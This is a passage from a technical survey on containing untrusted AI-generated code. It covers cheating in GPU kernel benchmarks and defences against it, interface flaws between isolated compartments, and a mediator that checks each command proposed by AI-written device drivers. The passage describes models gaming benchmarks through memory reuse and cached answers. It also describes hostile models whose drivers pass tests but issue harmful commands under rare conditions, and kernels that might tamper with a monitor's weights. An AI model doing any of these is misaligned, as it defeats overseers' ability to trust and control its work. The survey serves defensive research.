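This separation could fail in KernelBench, a widely used collection of such tests. Its evaluator ran the reference first, and the tested kernel could then receive the memory that still contained the correct output. *Kevin* (2025) fixed this by running the tested kernel before the reference, and moved the evaluation to a sandboxed process so that a crash would not stop the model's training. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists memory reuse among the common ways of cheating.

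Benchmark loopholes can greatly inflate published speedups. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a later Sakana AI system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Their evaluator varies the inputs and starting values, and measures speed in several ways.

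Some newer benchmarks isolate the evaluator from the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes. It measures how long a complete language model takes to respond, so the measured time includes work on any thread or process. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) starts a separate process for each input size and checks the output on random and unusual inputs.

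Process separation doesn't stop a kernel from saving an answer during the correctness test and returning it during the timed runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) addresses this by copying the inputs and using a custom memory allocator, so the kernel can't recognise a repeated input by its address. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit for speed only if the output is valid and the evaluator can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel.

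Other checks look for cheating in the source code. *KernelGenBench* (2026) scans it for forbidden calls, such as those that hand the work to an existing library. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) combines hidden tests with an audit by two language models. Such audits are useful for finding suspicious kernels but too unreliable to protect weights. In tests by Lange and colleagues, a language model tuned to detect memory-access errors was about 80% accurate on 30 kernels whose errors were ordinary mistakes rather than deliberate attacks.

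Combined checks can still reduce cheating substantially. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* reports on three public competitions that added fixed rules, limits based on what the hardware can do, and a language model as judge. Cheating fell from 3.45% of 141,800 submissions to 0.37% of 40,998. These figures include only detected cheating, and they concern kernels written to get a higher score. They offer little evidence about kernels written to steal or alter a monitor's weights, which none of these benchmarks tested.

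## AI-written device drivers that may only propose actions

Memory isolation limits what untrusted code can read and change, but the code still has to exchange data and requests with the trusted part of the program. A malformed value can make the trusted part damage its own memory, and even a well-formed request can do harm, such as a disk write to the wrong block. A design published in September 2026 addresses wrong requests from AI-written device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as disks. These drivers can only propose commands, and a trusted program checks each one against what the operating system asked for.

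### Flaws in the interface between compartments

When developers divide an existing program into isolated compartments, ordinary function calls become calls between parties that don't trust each other. The older code usually still trusts whatever it receives. Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, sort the resulting flaws into three groups:

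- *Leaked data.* The trusted side hands over more than it should, such as a memory address or the remains of a secret in a reused buffer.
- *Corrupted data.* The trusted side uses a pointer, size or object that the untrusted side has altered.
- *Wrong order or timing.* The untrusted side calls functions in an order the developers didn't expect, or changes shared data after the trusted side has checked it.

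The image program ImageMagick has a flaw of the second kind. The library libghostscript can call an ImageMagick function to deliver a message, supplying the message's address, length and destination. ImageMagick didn't check these values, so a hostile library could make it write to any address. This wouldn't break the isolation, because ImageMagick itself would do the writing, as a confused deputy like the kernel in Cerberus's threat model. To fix this, ImageMagick has to choose the destination itself and check the address and length before copying.

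### What ConfFuzz found

Lefeuvre and colleagues built a fuzzer called ConfFuzz to measure how common such flaws are. A fuzzer feeds altered data to software until something breaks. ConfFuzz runs an undivided program and alters the data that crosses a chosen internal boundary, including arguments, return values and shared memory. A memory checker reports any crash on the trusted side. ConfFuzz then removes duplicate crashes, reproduces each remaining one and searches for the smallest set of changes that causes it. The results show what could go wrong if developers isolated the two sides without adding checks.

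The study covered 25 applications and 36 interfaces in 39 combinations. ConfFuzz found 629 distinct flaws from 15,371 crashes, and all but three combinations had at least one flaw. More than three quarters of the combinations had at least one flaw that let the untrusted side cause an improper write. About two thirds of these write flaws let the attacker choose the address.

The number of functions in an interface did not predict the number of flaws. The Apache web server passes requests to its Markdown module through a single function, but ConfFuzz found 71 flaws there. The function passes a structure with more than 75 fields, many of them pointers to the server's internal data. Isolating the library underneath the module, which has four functions but no access to those internals, reduced the number of flaws by a factor of 5.5. The three combinations without flaws all used interfaces that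 only send data to the untrusted side.

Interface flaws can also expose isolated secrets. Lefeuvre and colleagues tried two ways of isolating the keys in the encryption library OpenSSL, and in each, a single flaw was enough to extract a key. One cause was an encryption function that let its caller specify where the key was. To be safe, the function would have to be redesigned to keep its own record of valid keys and reject input or output buffers that overlap them. ERIM's protection of NGINX's session keys depends on an equally careful interface.

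The count of 629 may understate the problem, because ConfFuzz did not look for data leaks or for data that changes after it is checked but before it is used. In some tests, it also reached only a few percent of an interface's functions. But the count may also overstate the problem, because a crash under altered data shows only a potential vulnerability, and some of these would be hard to exploit.

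Finding and fixing these flaws automatically is difficult. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and concluded that more automation reduces developers' work but weakens security, because automatic tools capture less of a program's meaning. Language models have a related weakness. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) had GPT-5 try ten times to repair one flaw in Apache. In half of the attempts, the model put the check inside the untrusted compartment, where an attacker could remove it. The paper's own system, which used a description of the trust boundary and an analysis of the crash, put the check in the right place every time. This is an early result for a single flaw, and the repair still accepted a valid pointer to corrupted data.

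### RLBox makes the compiler demand a check

Firefox's developers faced the same problem when they isolated libraries that decode images, sound and video. They made numerous mistakes at the boundary and discovered many only after building RLBox, according to *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020). RLBox marks data from a library as `tainted`. The mark is part of the data's type, so it carries over to any result calculated from that data. The developer has to supply a validation function before the browser's code can use such a value to make a decision.

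RLBox automatically checks that pointers from the library point to the library's own memory, and it blocks any pointer to the browser's memory from being passed to the library. If a value is in shared memory, the compiler requires a validation function that copies the value before checking it, as Secpoline does. The library can call back only browser functions that the developer has registered, and the developer can unregister them when they are no longer needed.

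Suppose an image has 600 rows of 800 bytes, so its buffer holds 480,000 bytes. The decoding library reports the next row's number, and the browser multiplies it by 800 to find where to store the row. The largest safe position is 479,200, which leaves room for exactly one row. If the library reports row 700, the position is 560,000, and the validation function rejects it before the browser can write outside the buffer.

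Narayan and colleagues applied RLBox to six libraries, which took a little over two days per library on average. RLBox identified about 100 places that needed validation, and the developers covered them with 35 short functions. RLBox's own checks slowed image rendering by less than 1%. The complete system, with isolation based on Native Client, increased page loading time by 3% and peak memory use by 25%.

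RLBox can require a validation function, but it can't verify that the function is correct. Developers can also remove the `tainted` type without any check. This is safe for pixel colours, for instance, because any value is a valid colour.

A correct range check also can't detect a value that is allowed but wrong. If the library reports row 5 instead of row 6, the browser stores the data safely, but in the wrong place. This causes only a visible error in an image, but the same mistake in a disk driver can destroy a file.

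### Drivers that a model rewrites for each machine

Researchers already use language models to write and update drivers. *DS2Agent* (2026) generates drivers from device datasheets, and *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (2026) tests how well models can adapt Linux drivers when the kernel's interfaces change. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) consider a more radical practice in which the operator maintains only a specification of what the driver should do, and a model writes a new driver for each deployment, tuned to its hardware and workload.

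The model that writes the driver may be hostile, for example because someone has compromised its provider, poisoned its training data or planted instructions in its input. Its driver might behave well in every test and issue a harmful command only under a condition the tests never create. An operator could check the answer to a database query afterwards and run the query again, but by the time anyone checks a disk write, it may already have destroyed the only copy of the data.

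Hu and colleagues give the driver no access to the device. A fixed, handwritten program called the mediator controls the device and serves as the reference monitor. The driver proposes actions to carry out a request, and the mediator decides whether to perform them. Replacing the driver doesn't change the mediator or give the new driver more authority.

### Observe, propose, validate, commit

The mediator works from a specification of each operation. For a disk write, the kernel's request fixes the operation, the first block, the length and the memory buffer that holds the data. The driver may choose only a free slot in the device's command queue. The specification also lists the possible results, which are success, a device error and a partial write.

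After the kernel sends a request to the mediator, the protocol has four steps:

1. **Observe.** The driver asks which queue slots are free and which memory buffers the device may use. The mediator answers and issues a token that the driver can't forge. The token is valid for a limited time and belongs to this request and this version of the information. A later observation cancels it.
2. **Propose.** The driver submits one device command together with the token.
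3. **Validate.** The mediator takes a lock, so that it handles one proposal at a time. It rejects the proposal if the token has expired, if the driver has used it before, or if the information behind it has changed. It then compares the fixed parts of the command with the kernel's request and checks that the chosen slot is free. The token becomes invalid whether or not the proposal passes.
4. **Commit.** The mediator sends the command to the device and reads the actual result. It records the result as the specification prescribes and reports it to the kernel.

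If validation fails, nothing reaches the device, and the driver can observe again and make a new proposal. The single-use token prevents a driver from submitting an approved write twice. The driver also can't misreport the result, because the mediator gets it directly from the device.

The driver must have no route to the hardware except through the mediator. The mediator needs an isolation method, such as a separate process, to keep the driver away from the kernel and the device's control registers. It must also control direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write memory without involving the processor. Protection keys have no effect on DMA, just as they have none on a GPU, so the mediator uses an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach.

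### A write to the wrong block

In Hu and colleagues' example, the kernel needs to write eight blocks from buffer B, starting at block 100. The driver proposes a write that starts at block 200.

| Part of the command | Kernel's request | Driver's proposal | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | write | write | match |
| First block | 100 | 200 | **mismatch** |
| Length | 8 blocks | 8 blocks | match |
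| Source | buffer B | buffer B | match |
| Queue slot | driver's choice | a free slot | allowed |

The mediator rejects the proposal because 100 and 200 differ, and the data at block 200 stays intact. Other common protections would have allowed the write:

| Protection | What it checks | Why the write passes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory protection | Which memory the driver accesses | The driver uses only its own memory |
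| IOMMU | Which memory the device accesses | Buffer B is permitted, and the IOMMU never receives the block number |
| Device-safety monitor | Whether a command is safe for the device | Block 200 exists, and the monitor doesn't have the kernel's request |
| Tests before use | Behaviour on selected inputs | The tests may not include this block |

The device-safety monitor in the table is an older idea. Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism*, moved drivers out of the privileged part of the Nexus operating system and checked their interactions with devices against a safety specification. The drivers performed about as well as trusted drivers inside the kernel, and the extra processor use was acceptable for most applications. This result is encouraging for the newer design, which also checks every command, but its mediator has to do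 more work for each command.

The comparison works because the kernel's request determines almost every detail of the correct command. Many tasks for AI agents are specified much less precisely. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, no trusted record lists the files it should delete. A monitor can keep the agent inside that folder, but it can't use this method to check whether a particular deletion is correct.

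### Six conditions for checking actions

The level at which the monitor intercepts actions determines whether it has enough information to check them. Hu and colleagues compare commands to a device with the block writes that a file system produces when it creates, renames or deletes files. Device commands meet these three conditions, and block writes don't:

| Condition | Device command | File system's block write |
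|---|---|---|
| *Legibility:* one action shows which operation it belongs to | The command itself states that it is a write | A change to a directory block could create a folder, delete one or corrupt the disk |
| *Observable inputs:* the monitor has all the information that the rule depends on | The mediator holds the request and knows which buffers are permitted | The write doesn't show which user asked for it, so the monitor can't check that user's permissions |
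| *Correlatability:* the monitor can group actions by operation and put them in order | One proposal is one complete operation | Writes from several operations mix together without labels |

A monitor that checks block writes would have to reconstruct information the writes lack, such as the operation and the user's identity, and would end up reimplementing much of the file system. It could instead intercept requests such as "create this folder", which include that information. It would then have to keep its own record of every file name and a digest of every file's contents, whereas for a disk driver it needs only a short list of slots and buffers.

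The remaining conditions depend on how the operator builds the system:

- *Completeness.* Every change outside the driver must go through the mediator. Memory that the driver shares with the kernel would break this rule, and so would DMA that the mediator hasn't authorised.
- *Enumerable outcomes.* The specification must list every kind of result that the device can return. The mediator doesn't need to know why a write failed, but it has to know what to record when it does.
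- *Explicit durability.* A successful write may still be in the device's temporary memory, and a power failure would erase it. The driver must therefore propose a separate flush command to make the data permanent, and the mediator checks that the device has confirmed it.

### Why not rely on a proof

An operator could instead require a mathematical proof that each new driver follows its specification, and then let it control the device directly. Hu and colleagues object that such a proof protects the device only if the hardware model is complete, the tools that compile the driver to machine code are correct, and the machine runs exactly the program that was proven. If any of these assumptions is false, the driver can issue a harmful command without warning. Each new driver also needs a new proof, whereas the mediator stays the same.

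Another objection to requiring proofs is that a hostile model might not supply one. This is weaker than the objection about hardware, because the operator can refuse to run a driver without a proof, which makes the device unavailable but doesn't damage any data. The hardware objection is that a proof needs a model of how the device behaves, while the mediator needs only a list of the results it can return.

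Hu and colleagues concede that a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine needs no mediator. They also don't claim that the mediator reduces the amount of trusted code. The mediator needs a correct specification, an interpreter for it, and adapters that translate approved commands into the signals a particular device expects. A mistake in an adapter could send a write to the wrong block after the mediator has approved the right one. Proofs remain useful alongside the mediator because it rejects fewer proposals from a driver that usually makes correct ones.

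### What the design leaves open

*Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* is a position paper. Hu and colleagues have not built the mediator, measured its speed or formally proved its guarantee. They promise only that the sequence of completed actions will be one that the specification allows, provided that all the trusted parts work. The promise leaves out three kinds of failure:

- *Loss of service.* A hostile driver can propose nothing, keep asking for new observations, or always make the slowest permitted choice. The operator needs time limits and perhaps a simple trusted driver as a fallback.
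- *Timing channels.* A driver could reveal information through the timing of its proposals.
- *Faulty specifications.* If the specification allows a harmful write, the mediator will carry it out.

Performance is also uncertain because the mediator handles commits one at a time. If it held its lock for two microseconds per command, the device could receive at most 500,000 commands a second. If it held the lock until the device had finished a write that took 100 microseconds, the limit would be 10,000 a second, and the device's command queue would serve little purpose. Other drivers can keep preparing proposals in the meantime, but those proposals may be based on outdated information by the time the mediator checks them, and the drivers would then have to start again. Hu and colleagues consider it reasonable to doubt whether drivers are simple enough for the checks to add little overhead, and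 suggest deciding device by device.
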